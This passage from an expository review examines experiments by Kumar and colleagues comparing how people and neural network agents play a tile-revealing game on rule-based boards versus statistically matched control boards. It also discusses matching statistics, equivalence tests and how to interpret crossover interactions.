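Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The single changes that slowed people down most were hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different. Both removed very general expectations, and both had a larger effect than removing the knowledge that keys open doors. The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty of the hardest version, because many people gave up before finishing it.

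The altered screens might have been harder for any player to read, regardless of prior knowledge. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too difficult for agents at the time. The agent needed about four million actions for the original version, and three of the four visual changes made no significant difference. The fourth, which made similar things look different, nearly doubled the number of actions. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which has its own bias because it processes similar-looking patches of the screen in the same way. The averages cover only five successful runs per version, so the check could have missed smaller effects.

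### Does a good score show a bias or only practice?

People may do well on a task just because they have practised it. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew virtually nothing about chess to memorise positions, and their recall improved over 15 sessions. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports that 51 students with six to 24 months of chess training already remembered real positions better than random ones.

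But practice can also create an inductive bias, as training does in an agent, if it leaves a preference that extends to new cases and not only memories of particular ones. In a further test, Chase and Simon's master recognised four of nine positions from published games, but recalled them hardly any better than the rest, at 83% against 79%. His advantage therefore came from something more general than remembering those games.

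A preference that persists when it doesn't help is better evidence of bias than a high score. The people who chose compositional continuations for spectral curves showed such a preference. Dubey and colleagues found another in a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty people took the princess to be the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' expectation probably came from other games, but here it was a bias that reduced their reward.

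Practice at the tile game cannot explain why people did better on the elicited 4 × 4 boards than on the control boards, because it would have helped with both. Years of seeing lines, letters and simple shapes might explain it, but that would still be a bias, and an agent could have it or lack it however people acquired it. A more serious difficulty is that the elicited boards might be easier for some reason unrelated to what people expect, such as having more red tiles next to each other. Ruling this out depends on how closely the control boards match the elicited ones.

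## Building a control that matches the statistics but not the rule

A control distribution has to keep whatever makes a board easier for any player, such as the number of red tiles and how closely they cluster, and remove only the rule. Scrambling the tiles, as Chase and Simon scrambled chess positions, would also break up the clusters. On a 7 × 7 board, 84 pairs of tiles share an edge. If the red tiles form a solid 3 × 3 block away from the border, 12 of these pairs contain one red and one blue tile. Scattering the same nine red tiles at random raises the number to about 26. A player who knows nothing about rectangles and only clicks next to red tiles will therefore do worse on the scattered board.

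Kumar and colleagues instead trained a neural network on boards made from rules, then used it to generate new boards. How well this works depends partly on the rules they started from.

### The rules behind the structured boards

In the 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues used a grammar, a set of rules that builds a pattern step by step. They adapted it from a 2008 model of how people infer structure, by Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum. The program picks a start tile, which is also the red tile the player sees first, and builds one of three forms with equal probability:

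- A chain adds a red tile on either side of the start tile and then keeps extending the line at both ends. The political spectrum from left to right has this form.
- A tree adds two red tiles at right angles to each other and then branches again from one of them, without ever filling a 2 × 2 square. Evolutionary trees are an example.
- A loop colours a 2 × 2 square red and then attaches further 2 × 2 squares. It stands for cycles such as the four seasons.

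After each step the program stops with probability 0.5, and it also stops if the next step would leave the board. At least half of the patterns therefore have at most one step, and each of these is a line of three tiles, an L of three tiles or a single square.

The 2023 study has eight rules, each with its own distribution. The supplement to the preprint by Kumar and colleagues explains how the program makes each board:

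| Rule | How the program makes a board |
|---|---|
| Copy | Draws a random 3 × 3 pattern and places it twice, without overlap |
| Symmetry | Picks a row or column as the axis and colours one tile on it red, then four times adds a red neighbour on one side and its reflection on the other |
| Rectangle | Picks two opposite corners and fills in the rectangle |
| Connected | Grows a small blue shape and colours the tiles around it red, so that they form a closed loop |
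| Tree | Uses the tree rule from the 2020 grammar |
| Cross | Picks a centre and draws two perpendicular lines through it, either upright or diagonal |
| Pyramid | Stacks shrinking rows on a base of 3, 5 or 7 tiles, then turns the result by a random multiple of 90 degrees |
| Zigzag | Draws a run of tiles across and an equally long run down, and repeats until it reaches the edge |

The ideas for copy, symmetry, rectangle and connected came from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about patterns that are hard for very simple neural networks to learn. The other four are general shapes. All eight are easy to put into words, and none depends on a particular board.

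### How a network makes the control boards

The procedure is Gibbs sampling, as in the chains of people who filled in hidden tiles, but with a network in place of the participants:

1. Take a rule-made board and hide one tile at random.
2. Train a small network, with three layers of 49 units, to work out the colour of the hidden tile from the other 48. Repeat this over many boards and hidden tiles.
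3. Start a new board by making each tile red or blue with equal probability.
4. Hide one tile of the new board, read off the network's probability that it is red, and colour it red with that probability.
5. Do the same for every other tile, in random order. This completes one sweep.
6. After 20 sweeps, keep the board as one control board and start again from another random one.

In 2020 a single network learned from all the chains, trees and loops, reaching about 99% training accuracy. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, typically to between 95% and 99%. Because most tiles are blue, a network can score highly without learning much. On a board with three red tiles, a network that always guessed blue would get 46 of the 49 tiles right, or 94%.

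Steps 3 to 6 only produce the boards. They resemble the tile game because both involve guessing covered tiles, but the network always bases its guess on 48 tiles, whereas a player starts with one.

To justify the 20 sweeps, Kumar and colleagues cite a 1990 result about random walks. A walk that flips randomly chosen tiles, with all boards equally likely in the long run, needs about ¼ n log n steps before the starting board stops mattering, where n is the number of tiles. They put this at around 20 steps for 49 tiles, which is the value for base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms give about 48. Twenty sweeps make 980 steps, far more than either figure. But the network makes some boards much more likely than others, and a chain like that can stay near one kind of board much longer than an unbiased walk, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that 20 sweeps are enough. This matters less because the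 control boards only need to have the right statistics, which researchers can measure directly.

### Why the statistics survive and the rule may not

Kumar and colleagues point out that the probabilities of each tile given all the others contain all the relevant statistical information about the boards. If the network had learned these probabilities perfectly, and the chain could reach every board, Gibbs sampling would reproduce the structured distribution, including the rule. The control boards differ from the structured ones because the network is imperfect.

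An imperfect network is more likely to get some features wrong than others. A tile surrounded by blue is nearly always blue, and a tile between two red ones is often red. A network can learn these patterns from a few nearby tiles, and they are enough to produce about the right number of red tiles in clusters of about the right size. A rule may also relate tiles that are far apart, and those relationships are harder to learn.

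For the copy rule, suppose a network can tell where the two 3 × 3 patches are but cannot compare them. The program drew each tile of the pattern at random, so the network's best prediction for any hidden tile in a patch is a 50% chance of red. After one sweep, both patches are still there and have as many red tiles as before on average, but the chance that they match is only 1 in 512.

Small errors also add up. If a network gave the wrong colour to 1% of tiles, independently of one another, 39% of sweeps would contain at least one wrong tile. At a 5% error rate, 92% would. After a wrong tile, the network fills in the remaining tiles on a board that already breaks the rule.

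The network was not trained on such boards, or on random ones like those at the start of each chain. How it handles them depends on its inductive bias, so the control boards might suit other networks for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### Where the name "metamer" comes from

The 2020 study calls the control a "null task distribution". In 2023 Kumar and colleagues renamed it "task metamers", after a term from colour vision. Two lights are metamers if they contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look the same because they produce the same responses in the eye's three kinds of cone cell.

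Task metamers likewise come from different processes but share certain measurements. Nobody can tell two metameric lights apart under the same conditions, but people should do better on one kind of board than on the other.

### Three statistics for comparing boards

Kumar and colleagues checked the match with three numbers, which the 2020 study calls Ising statistics, after a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way:

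- Colour balance is the number of red tiles minus the number of blue tiles.
- The pair statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same colour minus the number with different colours. Neighbours share an edge, so diagonals don't count.
- The triple statistic does the same for groups of three, made up of a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour. A triple agrees if all three tiles have the same colour.

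Two 3 × 3 boards show what the triples add. The calculation includes only triples in a straight line.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | blue, blue, blue | red, red, blue |
| Middle row | red, red, red | blue, blue, blue |
| Bottom row | blue, blue, blue | blue, red, blue |
| Colour balance | 3 − 6 = −3 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Pairs | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Straight triples | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

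Board A has a line through the middle and board B has no obvious pattern, yet they have the same colour balance and the same pair statistic. Only their triple statistic differs. If it also counts triples that turn a corner, it is −16 for board A and −12 for board B, so the boards still differ, but board B now has the higher value.

Sometimes even the triples don't separate a board that fits the copy rule from one that breaks it. For example, a 7 × 7 board fits the rule if it has two horizontal bars of three red tiles, one in the second row (columns 2 to 4) and one in the sixth row (columns 4 to 6). Replacing the lower bar with a vertical one in the sixth column (rows 4 to 6) breaks the rule, but both boards have a colour balance of −37, a pair statistic of 52 and a straight-triple statistic of 34. Including the triples that turn a corner would not separate them either.

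### How close is the match?

In the 2020 study, none of the three statistics differed significantly between structured and control boards. In the 2023 study, Kumar and colleagues compared the boards separately for each of the eight rules and reported no significant differences except in the pair and triple statistics of the pyramid and symmetry boards. They fairly describe the three averages as a "sanity check".

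The exceptions are hard to interpret without knowing how large the differences were. Eight rules with three statistics each make 24 tests, so about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if every match were perfect. A real difference in the pair statistic would matter for the game, however, because red tiles would cluster more on one set of boards. The z-score corrects for some of this, but most comparisons in the 2020 study used raw counts of blue tiles.

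The boards can also have the same averages but differ in other ways. In the copy example, the network that could not compare the patches would not change the mean of any of the three statistics, because no pair or triple is long enough to include both copies of a tile. But under the copy rule each random tile appears twice, so the number of red tiles varies more from board to board, with a standard deviation of 3 compared with about 2.1 for two unrelated patches. Comparing the spread as well as the mean would reveal the difference.

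Some control boards obey the rule by accident. In the 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues listed every board the grammar can produce and found some of the control boards on the list. This isn't surprising, because the grammar's most common patterns are so small that a network that has learned how nearby tiles relate could easily reproduce them. People did significantly better on the control boards that obeyed the rule than on the others, while agents showed no significant difference.

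This overlap makes the measured difference between the two distributions too small. Suppose people uncover, on average, four wrong tiles on boards that follow the rule and seven on boards that don't. If a fifth of the control boards follow the rule, the control average is 6.4, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.4. The control boards that follow the rule by chance also provide a check. They come from the same network as the other control boards, so the way they were made can't explain why people find them easier. The check is rough, since people played only 24 control boards and those that follow the rule may be simpler in other ways.

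### Why a non-significant difference does not show a match

In the 2022 study, Kumar and colleagues applied the same method to the 4 × 4 boards drawn from people's expectations, using a network with three layers of 16 units. The elicited boards had 8.4 red tiles on average (standard deviation 2.26), and the control boards had 7.4 (2.01). They report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.12), although it is nearly half a standard deviation.

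On a 16-tile board with eight red tiles, one of them already showing, a player who clicks covered tiles at random uncovers 7 wrong tiles on average before finding the last red one. With seven red tiles, the average is about 7.7. The elicited boards were therefore somewhat easier for a player with no expectations, although the z-score should remove part of this advantage.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two distributions had the same mean. It depends on the number of boards as well as the size of the difference, so equally badly matched sets of boards can give different p-values. With the means and standard deviations from the 2022 study, a standard t-test would give p = 0.31 for ten boards in each set, 0.12 for 23 and 0.001 for 100.

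Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, criticise the use of significance tests to check a match. They looked at experiments on language and the brain, where researchers often need two sets of words that differ in meaning but not in length or frequency. In the journal *Brain & Language*, they found 86 articles that reported known properties of the materials or participants. In 58 of these, researchers ran significance tests on the properties, and in 47 of the 58 they treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

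They object that such tests often miss real differences. With 20 items in each set, a t-test would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. With very large sets, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Sassenhagen and Alday also object that the test compares the populations that the items came from, when only the items that people actually received can distort an experiment.

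This second objection applies only partly to the tile game. For the boards that people played, researchers can count the red tiles and report the difference without statistical inference. An agent, however, trains on fresh boards from the whole control distribution, so the average of that distribution matters too. Researchers can easily estimate it as precisely as they need by generating thousands of boards with the network.

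An equivalence test would address the problem more directly. *Beyond p values* (2016) explains that an ordinary significance test needs an exact hypothesis, such as a difference of zero, even when the natural question is whether two averages are approximately equal. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a difference they can tolerate. They then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval, and accept the match only if the whole range falls within those limits. A small sample of boards widens the range, which makes a match harder to claim rather than easier.

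With 23 boards in each set, the figures from the 2022 study give a range of about −0.1 to 2.1 red tiles for the difference between the sets. The match would have failed if the researchers had allowed a difference of half a tile in either direction. It would also have failed with a limit of one tile, however many boards they had used, because the observed difference was already at that limit. The limit should depend on the game, for example on how many extra wrong tiles a difference would cause.

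Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the sets as closely as is practical, reporting the means, standard deviations and standardised differences, and including the remaining differences in the final analysis. For the tile game, this would mean a regression that predicts the number of wrong tiles from each board's three statistics and its distribution. If people still did better on structured boards after this adjustment, differences in those statistics would be a less likely explanation. The adjustment works poorly when the statistics are closely related to each other or to the rule, so it can't replace a good match.

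### What the statistics leave unmatched

Each of the three statistics covers at most three adjacent tiles. None directly measures whether a loop is closed, whether two halves mirror each other or how many separate clusters a board has. People might respond to any of these features without knowing the rule itself. Researchers could match these features too, but a control that matched every feature of the boards would reproduce the structured distribution. They therefore have to decide which features belong to the rule and which are side effects of it.

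Description length could count as part of the statistics or part of the rule. Someone who knows that a board shows a rectangle needs only about 10 bits (yes-or-no answers) to say which of the 784 rectangles it is. Specifying the positions of nine red tiles without a rule takes about 31 bits. In the 2022 study, Kumar and colleagues collected people's descriptions of the elicited boards and measured their length, but they did not use description length to match the control. People may therefore do better on structured boards because short descriptions are easier to remember and use, whatever the rule. Testing this would require a control made by a different rule that is just as short but means nothing to people.

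The statistics also don't determine the best score possible for an ideal player who knows the distribution exactly and makes the best use of every click. Suppose this player has uncovered one patch of a board and knows where the other one is. Under the copy rule, the player can find the remaining red tiles without a mistake. If the patches are unrelated, the player will uncover 3.5 wrong tiles on average in the second patch, even though the two distributions have the same mean on all three statistics.

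The difference could be reversed if a network kept producing the same few control boards, since an ideal player would soon recognise them. An agent's better score on the control might then reflect how predictable the boards are. A computer can estimate the ideal score for the rectangle rule by keeping track of every possible board, but for the control, researchers would first have to estimate how often each board occurs from a large sample. The nearest-neighbour heuristic is too simple to stand in for an ideal player.

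## Experiments in which people and agents find opposite tasks easier

In tile-game experiments published in 2020 and 2023, Kumar and colleagues found that, on average, people did better on structured boards and agents did better on control boards. They call this pattern a double dissociation.

The agents were small neural networks trained from scratch on the tile game alone. The main design had 120 recurrent units and roughly 100,000 weights, whereas large language models have billions. Later or larger systems might behave differently.

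### The 2020 experiment

Kumar and colleagues recruited 50 people online and randomly assigned half to the structured boards and half to the control boards. Each person played 24 boards in random order, with no practice beforehand. Points weren't worth money, but people had to find every red tile before moving on, so wrong clicks made the session longer.

At each step, the agent received the whole board, its last action and the reward that followed. The researchers trained one version on structured boards and another on control boards, for a million games each, and tuned the training settings separately. They then tested both versions on the same 24 boards per distribution that people had played, none of which had been used in training.

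People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the structured boards than on the control boards, while the agent uncovered more (p < 0.0001 for both). People played fairly well from the first board. Both groups of people improved over the session, but those with structured boards improved significantly more (p = 0.0006). People seem to have arrived with useful expectations and then adjusted them to the boards they saw.

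People beat this agent on both kinds of board, so its trouble with structured boards might have been part of a general weakness at the game. Kumar and colleagues considered two reasons why people did better even on the control boards. Some control boards fit the grammar by chance, and people did well on those. People may also expect red tiles to be close together, which helps on both kinds of board.

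To test the second explanation, the researchers compared people and the agent with the nearest-neighbour heuristic, which only clicks next to red tiles. People did better than the heuristic, but the agent did worse, even after a million practice games. This showed that the agent had not made full use of the fact that red tiles cluster.

### Why the convolutional layer mattered

The first agent passed the board through fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which tiles are neighbours. If someone rearranged the 49 tiles in the same way on every board, such a network could learn the game just as well, but a person would find it extremely hard.

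Kumar and colleagues replaced the first of these layers with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter to every patch of the board. The network combines neighbouring tiles from its first layer, and what it learns about one part of the board carries over to the rest. This changes the agent's inductive bias. The new layer has fewer weights than the old one, so extra capacity can't explain any improvement.

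The convolutional agent did better than the heuristic. It also did better than people on the control boards, but still did worse than them on the structured boards (p < 0.0001 for both). Like the first agent, it did better on the control boards than on the structured ones.

General weakness is a poor explanation for the agent's losses on structured boards, because the agent beats people on other boards with the same measured statistics. The new layer helps an agent find clusters, which both sets of boards contain. People kept their lead only on the boards generated by a rule. They may have done so by using the rule, but other differences between the two sets could also explain it.

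### When mistakes happen during a game

A player who uses a rule should make most mistakes early, before working out which pattern the board contains. For example, a chain extends equally in both directions from the first red tile the player sees. If the tile to the right is red, the chain is horizontal, and the tile to the left must be red too. If the tile to the right is blue, the chain is vertical. As long as the game continues, the next tile at each end is also red. A player who knows that the board is a chain therefore never has to uncover more than one blue tile.

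People don't know at the start whether a board is a chain, a tree or a loop, so they need a few clicks to find out. Kumar and colleagues split each game in half and compared how often clicks revealed a red tile in each half. On structured boards, people's success rate rose in the second half (p < 0.0001), while the first agent's fell. On control boards, the agent's rate rose (p = 0.0014) and people's did not.

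The measure is biased towards the second half of a game, which always includes at least one success because every game ends with a red tile. This bias matters most in short games. People's games were shortest on structured boards, so it may explain part of their improvement there, but it can't explain why the agent got worse on the same boards.

On one chain board, the researchers also recorded the share of people and the share of agents that chose each tile at each step. From the fifth step on, people chose only tiles along the line, while agents still chose some blue tiles away from it. One board isn't enough to show how common this was, but this result is consistent with the difference between the halves.

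People's advantage on the control boards that fit the grammar by chance (p < 0.0001) adds to this evidence. These players, in the control group, had not practised on a set of rule-made boards, so they probably had the relevant expectations before they started.

### Eight rules and 800 people

The 2020 results might have been specific to one grammar, whose most common boards are very small. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight rules, each with its own control distribution. They preregistered the human experiments and recruited 800 people, 50 for each of the 16 distributions. Each person again played 24 boards.

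The main agent was a recurrent network with a convolutional layer, similar to the one that beat people on control boards in 2020. The researchers trained a separate version for each distribution, this time for two million games. They measured the performance of people and agents with z-scores, where lower is better.

The main test is whether people and agents differ in their performance gap, which is a player's advantage on structured boards over control boards. Suppose lower scores are better, and people average −1.5 on structured boards and −0.5 on control boards, a gap of 1. An agent that averages −0.9 and −0.6 has a gap of 0.3. Statisticians call this difference between gaps an interaction, and it can occur even when both players find the structured boards easier, as they do here. If the agent instead averaged −0.3 and −0.8, its gap would be −0.5, and the interaction would also be a crossover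 because the agent would find the control boards easier.

The interaction was far larger than chance would produce (F = 888.7, p < 0.001), and it was also significant for each of the eight rules. People had the larger gap for every rule except cross.

An interaction alone doesn't establish a crossover, so Kumar and colleagues also compared average scores, pooling all eight rules. The next table gives the sizes of the differences in standard deviations of individual players' averages, calculated from the published t-values.

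| Comparison | Who or what came out better | Size of difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on structured and control boards | Structured boards | 0.98 | < 0.001 |
| Agents on structured and control boards | Control boards | 0.63 | < 0.001 |
| People and agents on structured boards | People | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| People and agents on control boards | Agents | 0.10 | 0.341 |

The first two rows show a crossover in the pooled averages. The last row shows that people and agents performed almost the same on the control boards, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

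### Do agents beat people on control boards?

The introduction to the 2023 preprint states that neural networks do significantly better than people on control boards, but the difference was not significant in the pooled test. Kumar and colleagues kept both the statement and the test result in the journal version.

The agent beat people significantly on the control boards for seven of the eight rules. It did much worse than people on the control boards for the remaining rule, cross, so the pooled average does not show its advantage on the other seven. As an invented illustration, a player who leads by 0.3 on seven rules and trails by 2 on the eighth has an average lead of about 0.01. The evidence therefore supports an advantage for the agent on most of the control distributions, but not on control boards overall.

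The supplement to the preprint by Kumar and colleagues gives the results for each rule. In the table below, "neither" means the difference was not significant.

| Rule | Easier boards for people | Easier boards for the agent | Better player on structured boards | Better player on control boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Structured | Control | People | Agent |
| Symmetry | Neither | Control | Neither | Agent |
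| Rectangle | Structured | Structured | People | Agent |
| Connected | Structured | Control | People | Agent |
| Tree | Structured | Neither | Agent | Agent |
| Pyramid | Structured | Control | People | Agent |
| Cross | Structured | Structured | Neither | People |
| Zigzag | Structured | Neither | People | Agent |

Only copy, connected and pyramid show a full crossover, in which people did significantly better on the structured boards and the agent did significantly better on the controls. Pyramid is a weaker case than the other two because its control boards did not match the structured ones on the pair and triple statistics.

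The table also corrects the count for structured boards. According to the text of both versions, people beat the agent on these boards for every rule except cross, which would make seven rules. The preprint's figures show a significant lead for people on only five. The difference was not significant for symmetry and cross, and the agent did better on tree.

### Exceptions for people and for the agent

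People did about equally well on symmetry boards and their controls (p = 0.35). Kumar and colleagues suggest that symmetry may be hard to recognise in this game. The player has to find the axis, which can be horizontal or vertical, while most of the board is still covered. Symmetry is the other rule whose controls did not match on the pair and triple statistics, which makes the lack of a difference harder to interpret.

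Rectangle and cross are exceptions for the agent, which did significantly better on the structured boards for both. People also did better on the structured rectangle boards, and by a larger margin. With crosses, the agent had the larger gap between structured and control boards, because it played the structured boards about as well as people did and the control boards much worse.

Kumar and colleagues take these exceptions as a sign that the agent could learn some abstractions. The cross boards consist of two straight lines through one tile, so an agent might also do well on them by learning to continue a line, without representing the whole shape. Either way, after training on rule-made boards, this agent did not always do better on the controls.

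### What players did on half-finished boards

Average scores don't show which tiles people and agents chose. Kumar and colleagues therefore took partly completed boards and compared the agent's probabilities for the next click with the choices of ten people per rule. These people had already played the main set of boards from the same rule. The researchers describe four cases:

- On a symmetry board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue. Most people clicked one that had to be red, and the rest chose tiles that could still have been red.
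- On a pyramid board, the agent clicked below the base, where every tile was blue. Most people clicked a tile that filled out the base.
- On a copy board, everyone clicked near the place where the second copy had to be, and half of them chose a tile that the rule guaranteed to be red. The agent clicked elsewhere.
- On a connected board, everyone chose a tile that would close the loop. The agent's choice did not necessarily close it.

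These choices are more direct evidence of strategy than a total score is, because the rule and the agent's habits led to different tiles. The symmetry case also shows that people can use a rule even when it gives them no measurable advantage on average. With half the board visible, they may have found an axis of symmetry that was hard to see at the start.

The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They chose rules for which the agent's scores on structured and control boards differed especially widely, so the examples probably show its clearest failures. The examples don't show how often the agent broke a rule across all eight distributions.

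### Testing an agent on boards it never practised

In the main comparison, one version of the agent trained on structured boards and another on control boards, so their scores could differ because one kind of board was easier to learn from. Kumar and colleagues also took agents that had trained only on structured boards and tested them on both kinds.

For some of the rules with the largest differences between people and agents, the agents did at least as well on the unfamiliar control boards, although an agent normally does best on boards like those it trained on. The researchers also trained a single agent on a mixture of all eight rules. For seven of the rules, it did at least as well on the control boards, even though it had not trained on any of them.

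These results suggest that the agents had learned patterns that both sets share. If they had relied mainly on the rules, the control boards should usually have been harder for them. However, the controls may also have been easier for this kind of network in general, so the test doesn't completely isolate what the agents learned.

Agents did about equally well on copy boards whichever rule they had trained on, so practice with copy boards taught them little that they could not have learned from another rule, such as rectangles. Agents that trained on the zigzag controls, however, scored well on the controls for every other rule.

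### Three other architectures

Kumar and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with three other networks that researchers had linked to learning abstractions. An Episodic Planning Network adds a memory of recent boards and actions to the recurrent agent. A transformer treats the 49 tiles as a sequence and learns which tiles to combine. CoRelNet bases its choice on how similar each tile is to every other tile. Each network trained for eight million games, four times as many as the main agent.

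All three did better on control boards when the researchers pooled the eight rules (p < 0.001 for each), and all three differed significantly from people in their performance gaps. The exceptions were different for each design:

| Agent | Better on structured boards | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Main recurrent agent | Rectangle, cross | Tree, zigzag |
| Episodic Planning Network | Connected, pyramid | None |
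| Transformer | Connected, tree | None |
| CoRelNet | Symmetry, connected | None |

The agent did significantly better on the controls for every rule that the table doesn't list. Copy is the only rule for which all four designs did significantly better on the controls. This rule requires comparing two patches that may be far apart, and none of the four agents seems to have learned to do this well.

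The exceptions for the other rules show that a crossover depends on both the agent and the rule. For the connected rule, the main agent did better on the controls, but the other three did better on the structured boards. Testing only that rule could therefore have led to opposite conclusions, depending on the network. The additional designs were also generally weaker players than the main agent, despite their longer training, so their results don't show how the best possible agent of each type would perform.

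In 2020, Kumar and colleagues suggested that attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine parts of their input, might help agents learn abstract structure. In 2023, the two designs with attention did not remove the average advantage on control boards. This result is limited to the networks and amount of training tested, and the researchers stress that a bias towards abstract structure may still be learnable, perhaps with a different architecture or much richer experience. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) similarly suggests that specialised architectures, different training methods and richer data can all make a network's abstractions more human-like.

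*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) reports opposite results outside the tile game and with much larger networks. When a reference task used abstract symbols instead of English, the version that was easier for people was harder for language models.

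## What opposite results can prove about strategy

Kumar and colleagues take the opposite results as evidence that people use the rule behind a board while agents rely on statistical patterns. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The structured and control boards differ only in the rule.
2. People play better when the boards follow the rule.
3. Agents do not.
4. People and agents therefore use different strategies.

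If "strategy" just means policy, a single reliable difference in score is enough to show that two players' strategies differ, because players who chose tiles with the same probabilities would get the same average score on any set of boards. But one player might simply be worse, for example because it learns slowly or clicks carelessly. The opposite results matter because they seem to rule out this explanation and to link the difference to the rule.

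### Why unequal gains are weak evidence

Suppose people solve 50% of the control puzzles and 80% of the structured ones, while agents solve 80% and 95%. People gain 30 percentage points and agents gain 15, so people seem to benefit twice as much from the structure. Researchers also often measure success in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| | Control | Structured | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
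|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% (log-odds 0) | 80% (1.39) | 30 | 1.39 |
| Agents | 80% (1.39) | 95% (2.94) | 15 | 1.56 |

The agents gain more in log-odds. Both gain the same on a third scale, where 50% counts as 0, 80% as 1 and 95% as 2. All three scales put the scores in the same order, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. In his example, the probability of a correct answer falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Psychologists care about this probability because it reflects the quality of the stored information, but they rarely know how the two are related. Loftus drew four possible curves relating them. With two of the curves, the quality of the stored information also fell more in the first condition. With the third it fell equally in both,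 and with the fourth it fell more in the second.

Some knowledge of the curve can help. Loftus shows that if success rises more and more slowly as ability grows, the only pattern that remains ambiguous is one in which the difference between the groups shrinks as scores rise. The invented puzzle scores have this pattern, since the agents' lead falls from 30 points on the control puzzles to 15 on the structured ones.

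Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14, even though both increases are 10 km/h. They call an interaction removable if an order-preserving change of scale can make it disappear. Of 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on ageing, they classified only four as nonremovable.

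A comparison of two players on two sets of tasks measures three effects: the average difference between players, the average difference between sets, and the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the puzzle example, both average differences are 22.5 points, while the interaction, half the difference between the two gains, is only 7.5.

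This matters when researchers use the score to infer something they cannot observe, such as how much a player relies on a rule. It makes no difference to someone who cares about the score itself, such as a customer who pays per solved puzzle.

### Two kinds of crossover

A crossover can mean that people and agents find different puzzle sets easier, or that people do better on one set and agents on the other. Either can happen without the other, as these invented percentages of solved puzzles show.

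| Result | People, structured | People, control | Agents, structured | Agents, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sets are easier, but agents lead on both | 80 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| The leader changes, but both find the structured set easier | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Different sets are easier and the leader changes | 80 | 50 | 70 | 85 |

An order-preserving change of scale can stretch or shrink the differences in the table, but it can't change their signs. In the last row, the difference between sets is positive for people and negative for the agents, so no such change can make the two differences equal.

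This guarantee applies to changes made to the average scores, but changing each player's score before averaging can reverse the order. For example, two players who uncover 0 and 10 wrong tiles average 5, which is worse than two players who uncover 4 each. If researchers take square roots first, the averages are about 1.6 and 2, so the first pair scores better. Comparing medians or whole distributions of scores avoids this problem.

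Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe a borderline case, in which one of the differences seems to be zero. In theory such an interaction is nonremovable, but a non-significant test doesn't prove that two averages are equal. The pooled results from 2023 are borderline because the agent's small lead on control boards was not significant. The results for separate rules are stronger, because the leader changed significantly for five of the eight: copy, rectangle, connected, pyramid and zigzag.

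### Scoring each board against its own heuristic

In the tile game, each score is converted to a z-score using the nearest-neighbour heuristic's mean and standard deviation on the same board, so the conversion differs between boards. In the next example, the heuristic averages 3 wrong tiles on the structured board, with a standard deviation of 1, and 8 on the control board, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

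| | Structured board | Control board |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 wrong tile (z = −2) | 5 wrong tiles (z = −1.2) |
| Agent | 2 wrong tiles (z = −1) | 5 wrong tiles (z = −1.2) |

Both players uncover fewer wrong tiles on the structured board. But the agent's z-scores are better on the control board, so the scoring method has produced a crossover that is absent from the raw counts. The z-scores may still be the fairer measure, because two wrong tiles on an easy board can reflect worse play than five on a hard one. However, their fairness depends on whether the heuristic measures difficulty correctly.

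A change of leader doesn't have this weakness. On any one board, z-scoring subtracts the same mean from both players' counts and divides by the same standard deviation, so whoever had fewer wrong tiles still leads. Averaging z-scores over many boards gives some boards more weight than others, which could change who leads if the lead is small. But Kumar and colleagues (2020) found a change of leader in the raw counts, so z-scoring can't have produced it.

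### Unequal difficulty and reliability

Psychologists who study schizophrenia have faced a similar problem. Patients tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman, in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), recall that many of the deficits found this way were artefacts. A group that is weaker at everything falls furthest behind on the tests that best separate strong from weak performers, which tend to have items of medium difficulty.

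For example, suppose one player is better than another by one unit of log-odds on every item. If the weaker player solves an item 50% of the time, the stronger player solves it 73% of the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. If the weaker player solves an item 95% of the time, the stronger player solves it 98% of the time, so the gap is only 3 points even though the difference in ability is the same.

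Random error similarly shrinks the observed gap between two groups. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. If r is the reliability and d is the true gap in standard deviations, the observed gap is about d√r. A true gap of 1 appears as 0.95 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, but as only 0.63 if the reliability is 0.4.

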